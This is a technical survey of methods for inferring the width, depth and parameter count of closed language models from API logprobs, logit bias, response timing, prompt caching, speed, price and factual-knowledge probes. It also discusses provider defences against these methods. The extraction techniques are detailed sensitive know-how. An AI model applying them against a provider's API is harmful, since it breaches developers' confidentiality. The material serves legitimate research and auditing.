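The simplest defense is to remove logit bias. Developers use it to keep a model from producing certain words or to restrict its answers to a fixed format, though a list of banned tokens would cover some of those uses. A milder defense is to refuse requests that use logit bias and logprobs together, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A provider could also add noise to the logits, which would reduce quality somewhat, or look for suspicious patterns of requests.

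Limiting the number of biased requests per prompt would also help, since the attack needs logits for at least *d* tokens on each prompt. But the limit must not depend on *d*, or it would reveal *d*. The developer would also have to track requests across all its users, because an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

Other defences change the model. A developer could remove the bottleneck by inserting a layer wider than the vocabulary, with a non-linear step, just before the output. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, the final matrix would have more than 10 billion entries.

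A developer can more easily fake a larger width by adding extra columns to the output matrix after training and appending random numbers to each final vector. The extra columns are small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged but large enough to show up among the singular values. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look like a model with a width of 1,024.

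Padding makes this measurement less conclusive. A rank of 1,024 proves that a standard transformer's width is at least 1,024, but if the model is padded, it proves only that the last matrix has at least 1,024 columns, and the earlier layers may be narrower. There is no sign that OpenAI padded the five models in the table, since their measured widths matched the real ones. However, an outsider cannot assume that a model is unpadded if its developer has had time to prepare.

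Finlayson and colleagues argued that developers should leave these features in place. In their view, knowing the width doesn't help a competitor much, and customers benefit from being able to check which model they are paying for. They also thought removing logit bias would be effective, because nobody knew at the time how to recover full outputs without it.

### Working from one logprob at a time

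In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues showed that an outsider could still estimate the width without logit bias. Their method, NightVision, needs only the logprob of each token that the server draws. (A later phase uses response times to estimate depth and parameter count.)

Without a bias, a user sees a token's logprob only when the model produces that token. A user who sends "The capital of France is" a thousand times will mostly get "Paris", with the same logprob each time. To fill in a matrix, the user needs more than *d* tokens that the model produces under each of more than *d* different prompts. Ellis and colleagues call these tokens the common set.

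NightVision therefore looks for prompts after which the model gives no token a high probability. Each prompt is a string of five characters from groups such as Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols. A search program tries random strings, changes the best ones one character at a time, and keeps the 20,000 whose most likely next token has the lowest probability. NightVision then sends each prompt up to a million times at a temperature of 2. For one well-chosen prompt, the 100 most likely tokens held 68% of the probability at the normal temperature of 1 but only 14% at 2.

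The resulting table has a row for each prompt, a column for each token and many gaps. NightVision repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest share of gaps until no gaps remain, then analyses what is left.

How many samples does this take? If all *V* tokens were equally likely, the chance that a given token appeared at least once in *N* samples from one prompt would be 1 − (1 − 1/*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>. It has to do so for all *D* prompts, so the expected size of the common set is

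$$\mathbb{E}|\mathcal{C}| = V\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{V}\right)^N\right)^D$$

Ellis and colleagues proved that the common set contains at least *d* tokens with probability 1 − δ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln\left[1 - (m/V)^{1/D}\right]}{\ln(1 - 1/V)}, \qquad m = d + \sqrt{2d\ln(1/\delta)} + 2\ln(1/\delta)$$

Here *m* is slightly larger than *d* to allow for bad luck. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256. With 20,000 prompts and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives about 1.1 million samples per prompt, or 22 billion in all.

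Real models do not make all tokens equally likely, so the outsider needs more samples than in the uniform case. If the rarest tokens in the common set are ten times less likely than in that case, the outsider needs roughly ten times as many. Deleting the worst prompts reduces the number of samples needed, because a token no longer has to appear under every prompt. In a check on a 135-million-parameter model, the number needed was below the theoretical bound and within a small constant factor of it.

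The last step is to count the dimensions, which is harder than in the logit-bias attack. In that attack, the singular values drop sharply at the model's width, *d*. With NightVision's incomplete data, they decline gradually, and the real dimensions become hard to distinguish from BF16 rounding error. Ellis and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure that finds two reference points on the curve, takes the sharpest bend between them as the width, and rounds up to a multiple of 128. They tuned its settings on seven other models. The rounding usually helps, but it introduces an error when the true width isn't a multiple of 128. For example, gpt-oss-120b has a width of 2,880 (22.5 × 128), so even a perfect measurement would be rounded up to 2,944.

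### How accurate NightVision is

Ellis and colleagues tested the width estimate on 32 open models. It was exact for four and within 10% for 12. The average errors were calculated over different groups of models.

| Error in width | Models covered |
|---|---|
| 23% on average | All 32 test models, from 135 million to about 30 billion parameters |
| 9% on average | The mixture-of-experts models among the 32 |
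| About 40% on average | Larger models, with a budget of about 800 billion tokens |
| 49–64% | The hardest individual cases, all dense models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families |

Ellis and colleagues don't make clear which models are in the group with the 40% error. They describe the group in one place as dense models with at least 2 billion parameters, in another as models ranging from a 4-billion-parameter dense model to a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, and in the caption to their graph as dense models with at least 3 billion parameters plus MoE models.

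The 9% figure may not hold for the largest models, many of which use a mixture of experts (MoE). Ellis and colleagues suggest that MoE models are easier because each token passes through only a few experts. But narrowness may explain much of the advantage, since narrow models need a smaller common set, as Ellis and colleagues also note. Going by their model list, only six of the 32 test models are MoE, and none of those six has a width above 2,048. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an MoE model with a width of 7,168, would be a much harder target.

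They attribute the worst errors to a shortage of data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two landmarks came out at 1,655 and 3,077, so the procedure searched a range that excluded the true width of 4,096. On OLMo-3 7B, an open model with the same width, the landmarks were 3,585 and 4,730, and the estimate was nearly exact. The explanation is plausible because average errors fell as the budget grew. It would also mean that failures tend to be underestimates. A 64% underestimate would make a model with a width of 4,096 appear to have a width of about 1,500.

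An outsider studying a closed model would not know which kind of case they had. They could keep buying samples to see whether the estimate kept rising, but the median budget of about 400 billion tokens per model would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. The most expensive measurement that Carlini and colleagues made cost $800. Sampling that many tokens would also require about 10 billion requests, which would take nearly four months at a thousand per second.

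The actual bill could be lower. Ellis and colleagues assume that the user pays for the full prompt every time, but some APIs discount repeated text. OpenAI's chat interface also has a setting that returns up to 128 answers to a single prompt.

Losing logit bias has probably raised the cost of measuring width by more than Ellis and colleagues calculate. They put the increase at 12 to 190 times, but they compare NightVision with a version of the older attack that rebuilds the logits of the entire vocabulary. Measuring the width alone takes only slightly more logits than the width itself. For OLMo-2-7B, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,352, this makes the older attack about 24 times cheaper, so the increase is about 800 times rather than about 33.

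None of the 32 models has much more than 30 billion parameters or a width above 4,096. Ellis and colleagues ran them all on their own hardware and did not attack any closed API, so nobody has yet checked NightVision against a commercial model the way OpenAI checked the earlier attack.

### Which current models still return logprobs

NightVision needs logprobs, so it cannot be used on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, the Gemini 3.X models or Claude, at least through Claude's interface for OpenAI-format requests. It could still work on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only with reasoning turned off.

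Google's support for logprobs changed within the Gemini 3 series. A developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's forum, that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned logprobs until the day of the post, when the server began rejecting the requests. J_Kvt found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that logprobs still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's reply to J_Kvt covered only the 3.X models, so it doesn't establish whether later models will return logprobs.

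OpenAI's restriction may have little to do with these attacks. According to a participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, on OpenAI's forum, none of its reasoning models has offered logprobs since o1-preview (September 2024). Reasoning also interferes with the attacks, which all assume that the same prompt always produces the same final vector. A model that reasons before answering writes a different chain of thought on each request, so the vector behind the first word of its answer changes too. Ellis and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models that had it.

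With reasoning off, some OpenAI models provide roughly the access NightVision needs. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned the log probability of the sampled token. Requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives. If one of these models also accepted a logit bias, the cheaper 2024 attack might work again, but OpenAI notes only that support for such settings varies by model.

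The sampling settings matter as well. OpenAI's chat interface allows temperatures up to 2, the value that NightVision uses, but Anthropic caps temperature at 1 for requests in OpenAI's format. A participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suspected that OpenAI was restricting its models to the most likely tokens that together make up 98% of the probability. If so, the rarest tokens would never appear, and the common set would be smaller.

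Someone who sees only text could in principle estimate the probabilities by counting how often each token appears, but this would take too many samples to be practical. If a token has a probability of 1 in 100,000, estimating it to within about 1% requires seeing it around 10,000 times, which takes about a billion samples. Doing this for 4,096 prompts would take about 4 trillion samples, roughly 200 times the most that Ellis and colleagues drew for any model.

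## What response times, speed and price reveal about depth and size

On the same hardware, a larger model takes longer to answer and costs more to run. But an outsider doesn't know what hardware the developer uses, how many requests share it or how much profit the price includes. Any of these can affect speed or price as much as the model does.

### Prefill and decode

A server answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it runs the whole prompt through the network at once and produces the first output token. It also stores the vectors that later tokens will need for attention, called keys and values, in a KV cache. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, reading the cache instead of processing the prompt again. The time to first token (TTFT) therefore mostly measures prefill, and the gaps between later tokens measure decode.

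The work in prefill has two main parts. Each layer multiplies every token's vector by weight matrices whose size grows with *d*², so for a prompt of ℓ tokens this part grows as *L*·ℓ·*d*². Attention also compares tokens with one another. The number of pairs grows with ℓ², and each comparison takes about *d* multiplications, so this part grows as *L*·ℓ²·*d*. Doubling the length of a prompt doubles the first part and quadruples the second. For long enough prompts attention dominates, and the response time is roughly

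$$T \approx \beta\,L\,\ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where β depends on the speed of the hardware and software, and α is a fixed delay.

The prompts have to be very long. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two parts take equal time at about 16,000 tokens, according to a formula from Ellis and colleagues. At 32,000 tokens, the top of their procedure's range for this model, the matrix multiplications would still take about a third of the time. The equation ignores them, although fitting β to similar models corrects some of the error.

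### From response time to depth

NightVision, which estimates width from single logprobs, uses this equation in its second phase. Ellis and colleagues time models whose dimensions they know, then fit one β and one α to all of them. They time the target model in the same way, insert its estimated width and solve for *L*.

They timed each model at 24 prompt lengths, sending 100 requests per length, each asking for one output token. They then subtracted the time for a one-token prompt, averaged the results after dropping the most extreme values, and used only the 12 lengths best suited to the equation. More data barely improved the estimates for larger models, so they set the budget for this phase at 10 million tokens. That would cost $10 at $1 per million tokens, compared with about $400,000 to estimate the width.

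Timing reveals only the product of depth and width, *L*·*d*, so overestimating the width leads to underestimating the depth, and vice versa. Suppose the reference model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which multiply to 131,072. If the target's response time grows twice as fast with ℓ², its depth times its width must be 262,144. It would have 64 layers if its width were 4,096, but about 51 if its width were 5,120.

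### From depth to parameter count

NightVision then calculates the parameter count by assuming that the target is built like a Llama model:

$$P \approx 2Vd + L\,(2 + 2k + 3f)\,d^2$$

The first term counts the embedding table and the output matrix for a vocabulary of *V* tokens. The second counts the attention and feed-forward matrices in all the layers. It depends on *k*, the number of key-value heads divided by the number of attention heads, and *f*, the inner width of the feed-forward step divided by *d*. The full formula also counts the normalisation parameters, which are negligible.

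For Llama 3 8B, the vocabulary is 128,256 and the ratios are 1/4 and 3.5, so the bracket is 2 + 0.5 + 10.5 = 13. The first term is 2 × 128,256 × 4,096, or 1.05 billion, and the second is 32 × 13 × 4,096², or 6.98 billion. They add up to 8.03 billion, the model's actual size.

The size estimate is less reliable when the width is wrong. The formula's second term contains *L*·*d*², which is *L*·*d* multiplied by *d*. Timing determines *L*·*d*, so an error in *d* changes the size almost proportionally. If NightVision estimated Llama's width at 2,458, which is 40% too low, it would infer 53 layers and 4.8 billion parameters, and the parameter count would also be 40% too low.

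Without logprobs, an outsider would know only the product of width and depth, but could estimate each by assuming a typical ratio of width to depth. That ratio is 128 for Llama 3.1 8B, 118 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 80 for gpt-oss-120b and 43 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model. The inferred width varies with the square root of the ratio, so assuming a ratio that is wrong by a factor of two changes the size estimate by about 40%. That error is no worse than NightVision's average width error on larger models, and making the assumption costs nothing.

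The formula also assumes a dense model. With the correct width, depth and vocabulary and the default ratios, it would give the following results for four MoE models.

| Model | Formula | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.0B | 5.1B | 116.8B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2B | 3.4B | 30.5B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.1B | 1.3B | 6.9B |
| Granite 3.0-3B-A800M | 1.1B | 0.9B | 3.4B |

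The formula comes surprisingly close to the active counts. These developers apparently gave each token about as much feed-forward computation as a dense model of the same width and depth would. But the formula is supposed to estimate the total counts, which are 3 to 23 times as large as its results. The timing equation doesn't depend on how many unused experts are in memory.

### How accurate the timing estimates are

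Ellis and colleagues report an average error of about 53% for both depth and parameter count on models with at least 3 billion parameters, when given an accurate width. With their own width estimates, the errors were about 25% for depth and 65% for size. The best individual estimates were much closer, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B, which were off by 16% for depth and 14% for size. Errors on models below 3 billion parameters often exceeded 100%, probably because prefill doesn't dominate the response time at that size.

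On the test models with at least 3 billion parameters, the timing phase did no better than guesses made without looking at the target. Going by the paper's model list, there are 19 such models. Guessing 32 layers for all of them, the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, would give an average error of only 17%, and guessing 7 billion parameters would give an average error of 50%. The timing phase might do better than such guesses on a more varied group, since a guess of 7 billion would be useless for a model with a trillion parameters, but nobody has shown that it does.

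The conditions were also favourable. Ellis and colleagues ran the servers themselves and sent one request at a time to a model on a single GPU. They chose the prompt lengths using the target's published dimensions, including the size of its feed-forward step. They took the two ratios in the parameter formula from a registry of known models where they could, and otherwise used Llama 3 8B's values. For a closed model, neither the dimensions nor the ratios would be available.

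The timing equation fails for some designs. In Qwen 3.5, only some layers use attention whose compute grows with ℓ². The rest use a form whose compute grows in proportion to ℓ, so the model needs its own β, and an outsider who used the general value would count too few layers. Granite 3.0 8B has a crossover point of around 14,600 tokens but accepts at most 4,096, so its prompts never reach that point.

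Unknown hardware is a bigger problem. To transfer β from one type of GPU to another, Ellis and colleagues compare the average speed of a group of models on each. This worked about as well as using the same GPU for both, with errors still around 50%. But the correction assumes the two groups are about equally deep. If every model on a developer's servers were twice as deep as the reference models, the method would attribute the extra time to slow hardware.

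Response times from real services can differ greatly from the equation's predictions. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed logs from coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex. As the input grew from about 12,000 to 185,000 tokens, Codex's median time to first token (TTFT) rose only from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds, although a 15-fold increase in length should multiply the attention work by more than 200. TTFT probably rose so little because coding agents resend mostly the same text at every step, and the server doesn't process the repeated text again.

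### Prompt caching and OpenAI's embedding model

Many providers keep the KV cache of recent prompts. When a new prompt begins with the same text, the server skips that part of the prefill and responds sooner. NightVision builds its prompts by repeating a fixed passage, so on such a service its timings could reflect the cache instead of the full prefill. To avoid this, an outsider would have to start every prompt with different text.

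Caching also let researchers learn something definite about a closed model. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of response times. For the first, they sent prompts of 5,000 random letters that could not already be in the cache. For the second, they sent a random prompt up to 25 times to get it cached, then timed a prompt that shared its first 95%. They collected 250 response times for each set, in random order.

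If a provider doesn't use caching, both sets of response times come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of two samples and calculates the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance. They set the significance threshold at 1 in 100 million, and used stricter thresholds when they ran several tests.

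*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024, which detected caching at eight. At seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache, so one could in principle learn from a fast response what another had sent. OpenAI fixed this before the paper came out. A negative result doesn't rule out caching, because the test found none at DeepSeek even though DeepSeek's own API reported cache hits.

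The models they tested included OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into a vector for uses such as search. OpenAI had not published the model's architecture. Some embedding models are encoders, in which every token attends to the whole text. Others are decoder-only, like chat models, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

If someone changes the last word of a text, a decoder-only model's keys and values for the earlier words stay the same, so a server can reuse them, whereas in an encoder they change because the earlier words attend to the last one. text-embedding-3-small responded faster when two texts shared a beginning but had different endings, so Gu and colleagues concluded that it was decoder-only. They also checked that the embedding changed with the ending, which ruled out the server returning a stored answer. Their conclusion assumes that the model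 is a transformer.

This is much stronger evidence than NightVision's depth estimates. Both sets of prompts had the same length and went to the same service, so slow hardware or a poor connection would affect both. The researchers didn't need to calibrate anything. However, the method answers only a yes-or-no question, and for chat models the answer is almost always known already.

### Estimating size from generation speed

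Decode speed depends on size more directly than TTFT does, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every new token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token for a dense model on one GPU as

$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\; \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes used to store each one, *B* the rate at which the chip reads memory, *b* the number of requests it handles together (the batch size) and *C* its arithmetic speed. The first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the time to do the calculations.

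At 2 bytes per parameter, Llama 3 8B's weights take up 16 GB. An H100 GPU reads at most 3.3 TB per second, so reading them for each token takes at least 4.9 milliseconds, which allows about 200 tokens per second. Measurements on a single GPU follow this pattern fairly well. *HARISSA* (2026) lists times on an older A40 GPU of 7.9 milliseconds per token for Qwen 3.5 2B and 30.5 for Qwen 3.5 9B.

With a closed model, an outsider first has to separate decode from everything else. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) does this for Mercury 2, a closed model from Inception Labs, by fitting the total response time as

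$$T = \alpha \cdot (\text{uncached prompt tokens}) + \beta \cdot (\text{output tokens}) + \gamma$$

In this equation, β is the time per output token and γ covers fixed delays such as network latency. The fit gives a speed, but that speed would be a poor guide to size because Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which can produce several tokens in one pass.

Developers run large models on many GPUs. The chips share the work of reading the weights, but they have to exchange results several times in each layer, and each exchange adds a delay. Erdil shows that, as a result, the shortest possible time per token for dense models of typical proportions grows with about the square root of the parameter count. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters reached 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

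If time grows with the square root of size, estimating size from time means squaring the time, which magnifies any error. A model that runs twice as fast looks a quarter of the size, but several common techniques change speed without changing the parameter count. For example, quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and in speculative decoding a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The table applies the square rule to speeds from Erdil's calculations.

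| What changes | Speed in tokens per second | Effect on apparent size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B gains speculative decoding | 35 → 71 | Looks like about 100B |
| Llama 3 70B moves from V100 to H100 GPUs | 105 → 152 | Looks half as large |
| Weights go from 16 to 8 bits | about 26% faster | Looks 37% smaller |
| DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 671B parameters, compared with Llama 3 70B | 116 against 107 | Looks like about 60B |

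Decode speed also depends on the length of the prompt. In the Codex logs in *TraceLab*, the median speed fell from about 74 to 55 tokens per second as the input grew, which would make the same model look 80% larger if its size were estimated from speed. Scheduling and the state of the servers probably affected the speed too.

### Adding price to the estimate

Price gives some information that speed does not. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3 runs slightly faster than Llama 3 70B but costs about four times as much per token. However, price depends heavily on batching. An H100 can serve about 300 requests in a batch before calculation takes longer than reading the weights. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3 8B would cost about $2.70 per million tokens when serving one request at a time, and less than one cent with a batch of 300. Each user would see the same speed in both cases.

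In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) used speed and price to estimate the sizes of two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated how quickly and cheaply H200 GPUs could serve smaller versions of GPT-4, and concluded that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4. Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15, had around 400 billion.

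Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two, and the error may be even larger. The calculation assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI had not confirmed. GPT-4o also might not have been a scaled-down GPT-4, and a different ratio of total to active parameters would have changed the answer. The broader conclusion that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4 is more convincing, because GPT-4o was both much faster and much cheaper.

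Estimates like these also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index, published in November 2026, that compares chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity alone. An outsider who ignored such improvements would mistake faster hardware for a smaller model. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain as Opus 4.0*, a forum post from 2026, attributes the slowness and high price of Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 to a shortage of suitable Amazon chips rather than to the models' size. This is speculation, but it would fit the prices as well as an explanation based on size.

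Competition also affects prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about a 3-fold annual improvement to better algorithms. That leaves a factor of roughly two or three a year for hardware and competition, and price drops from those causes are not evidence of a model's size.

*Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, 2026) tries to estimate the sizes of closed models from price alone, without using speed. It collects data on about 276 models and fits a curve to the input prices of those with known parameter counts. The correlation between price and size rose from 0.38 among models from 2024 to 0.80 among those from 2026, but the size estimates are less promising than the higher correlation suggests.

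| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2–12 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10–530 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5–38 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14–150 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion | 20,000–1,030,000 trillion |

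Premoli and colleagues acknowledge that their size estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro is probably wrong, because its price lies far outside the range of their data. But they also estimate that GPT-5.2 is more than six times as large as GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 costs more. They fitted a separate curve for each year, and the two models fall on different curves.

Part of the problem is statistical, because Premoli and colleagues fitted price as a function of size and then inverted the equation to estimate size from price. In their 2026 fit, price grows with about the square root of size, so estimated size grows with about the square of price. But size explains only 58% of the variation in log price, and inverting such a loose fit exaggerates how steeply size rises with price. Predicting size directly from the same data would give an exponent of about 1.2 instead of 2, so doubling the price would roughly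 double the estimated size instead of quadrupling it.

Profit margins probably raise the size estimates further. Several companies can compete to host an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. A curve fitted to open-weight prices would therefore overestimate a closed model's parameter count, because part of the closed model's price is a higher margin.

### GPT-4's varying answers

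Some people have also tried to infer architecture from inconsistent answers. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most probable token, so it should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but GPT-4's answers varied. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) had described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model in July 2023, and later that year an argument circulated that the varying answers confirmed it. If each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens at a time, tokens from different users compete for places, so the expert that processes a given token depends on what other users are asking.

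This could happen, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced the problem to a more ordinary cause, rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. GPU software uses different orders for different batch sizes because that is faster, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

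Thinking Machines prompted Qwen3-235B-A22B with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

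LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest cause of nondeterminism. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of GPUs could change answers too.

Dense models use the same kinds of matrix multiplication, so their answers should vary too. If they do, seeing a model's answers vary should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it has experts. Qwen3-235B-A22B is an MoE model, so having experts doesn't make a model inconsistent once the rounding problem is gone. OpenAI's servers may still have limited the number of tokens per expert in 2023, which would have added a second source of variation, but nobody could have established that just by noticing that GPT-4 gave different answers.

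## Estimating parameter count from what a model remembers

Researchers can estimate a model's total parameter count from what it remembers, which they can test using only its text answers. Unlike speed and price, what a model remembers doesn't depend on the developer's hardware or profit margin. But estimates for one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, range from about 1.5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, depending mainly on how researchers score the answers.

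### Matching OpenAI's first API models to GPT-3

The idea grew out of a simpler method, comparing test scores. OpenAI published scores for eight sizes of GPT-3 in 2020, then sold four models, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without giving their sizes. In a 2021 blog post for the research group EleutherAI, Gao ran the four models on some of the same tests and looked for the sizes with the closest published scores. One test was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description.

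| API model | HellaSwag score | Closest GPT-3 version | Its published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 43.4% | 350M | 43.6% |
| Babbage | 54.5% | 1.3B | 54.7% |
| Curie | 68.5% | 6.7B | 67.4% |
| Davinci | 78.1% | 175B | 78.9% |

Gao called the matches suggestive rather than ironclad, but later measurements support at least two of them. The widths that Carlini and colleagues measured for Ada and Babbage match those OpenAI had published for the 350-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3.

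Gao had only eight candidates, all trained by the same developer in much the same way. Test scores are a poor guide to size among unrelated models, because developers keep getting better performance out of the same number of parameters. Li (2026) estimated in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month among open-weight models of the same size.

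### The argument from obscure facts

Li therefore looked for something that developers can't squeeze into fewer parameters. The argument goes as follows:

1. Some facts can't be worked out from other knowledge, such as the year in which a small town was founded. A model that reliably gets them right must have stored them.
2. A model can store only a limited amount per parameter. The experiments that Li cites put the limit at about 2 to 3.6 bits.
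3. A model that knows many such facts must therefore have at least a certain number of parameters.

If a model knows *F* facts of *b* bits each and can store *c* bits per parameter, its parameter count *N* must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{F\,b}{c}$$

For example, specifying a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, or 4.5 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. A model that stored a billion such years would need at least 4.5 billion parameters.

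The logic is sound, but nobody can ask a model a billion questions. Li's test has 1,400, and at 9 bits each the answers would fit in about 6,300 parameters. We can infer a model's size from the test only if the questions work as a sample, so that a model that knows half of them also knows about half of a vast number of similar facts. Nobody knows how many such facts there are, or how much of its capacity a given model uses to store them. Li avoids needing these numbers by measuring how test scores rise with size among open-weight models. This gives a statistical estimate, which can be too high or too low, instead of a strict lower bound.

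### Li's 1,400 questions

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, most of them easy. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A further 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or colleague connected with their work. Li added the remaining 97 to balance the set.

The questions fall into seven tiers of 200. Li sorted them using six "landmark" models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, placing each question in the tier of the weakest landmark that could answer it. The capital of Norway is in tier 1, the founding year of Eliot, Maine, is in tier 5, and the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada) is in tier 7, which contains the questions no landmark could answer.

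In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a correct answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a point. Li averaged the scores within each tier and then across tiers. As models grow, their scores on any one tier stay low, climb steeply over some range of sizes and then level off. Because the tiers climb at different sizes, the overall average rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of size. For 89 open-weight models, the line was

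$$A = 0.147\,\log_{10} N + 0.132$$

where *A* is the average score and *N* the total parameter count in billions. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solved the equation for *N*. GPT-5.5 scored about 0.72, which gave 9.7 trillion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 came out at 5.3 trillion and GPT-4o at 720 billion.

Size explained 91.7% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.917). The largest open model was about 12,000 times the size of the smallest, and over that range even a fit this good left a 90% prediction interval from one third of the estimated size to three times it. A change of one percentage point in score changes the estimate by 17%. The largest model in the fit, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, so Li's multi-trillion estimates also depend on the line continuing well beyond the data.

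For MoE models, scores tracked total parameters better than active ones, which makes sense if the experts each store different facts. The advantage is modest, since the typical error was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

### How the scoring changed the answer

Two other researchers soon reran Li's code and found that it changed negative tier scores to zero, a practice called flooring, although the paper said that tier scores could be negative. For example, if a small model guessed on a hard tier and got 5% right and 85% wrong, its score should be −0.80, but the code would record 0.

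Flooring helped small models most, because they guess wrong more often. This flattened the line, so a tenfold increase in size added about 15 points to the score instead of about 28. On a flatter line, a leading model's high score corresponds to a much larger size.

The two researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Most asked about a researcher who shares a name with another, so a model could not tell which one the question meant. Another question had an outdated answer for the highest peak in Bangladesh. Removing the floor and the flawed questions cut the largest estimates sharply.

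| Model | True size | Li's first estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | unknown | 9.7T | 1.5T |
| GPT-5 | unknown | 4.1T | 1.3T |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | unknown | 4.0T | 1.1T |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04T | 3.1T | 0.68T |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67T | 0.59T | 0.56T |

The corrected figures are not necessarily closer to the truth. R² fell to 0.815, and the prediction interval widened to a factor of 5.7 in either direction, so the range for GPT-5.5 runs from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion parameters. The researchers did not endorse the 1.5 trillion estimate but presented it as evidence that the method was too sensitive to arbitrary choices.

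Li largely agreed, and explained that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days. Li then recalculated the size of GPT-5.5 under different scoring rules, fitting the line either to all the open models or only to those with a mixture of experts. (These figures are for GPT-5.5 without reasoning, which is why the original rule gives 8.8 trillion here instead of 9.7 trillion.)

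| Points lost for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores set to zero? | All open models | MoE models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | makes no difference | 7.6T | 10.4T |
| 0.5 | yes | 8.3T | 8.4T |
| 0.5 | no | 3.1T | 4.2T |
| 1 | yes (original rule) | 8.8T | 7.8T |
| 1 | no | 1.9T | 2.6T |

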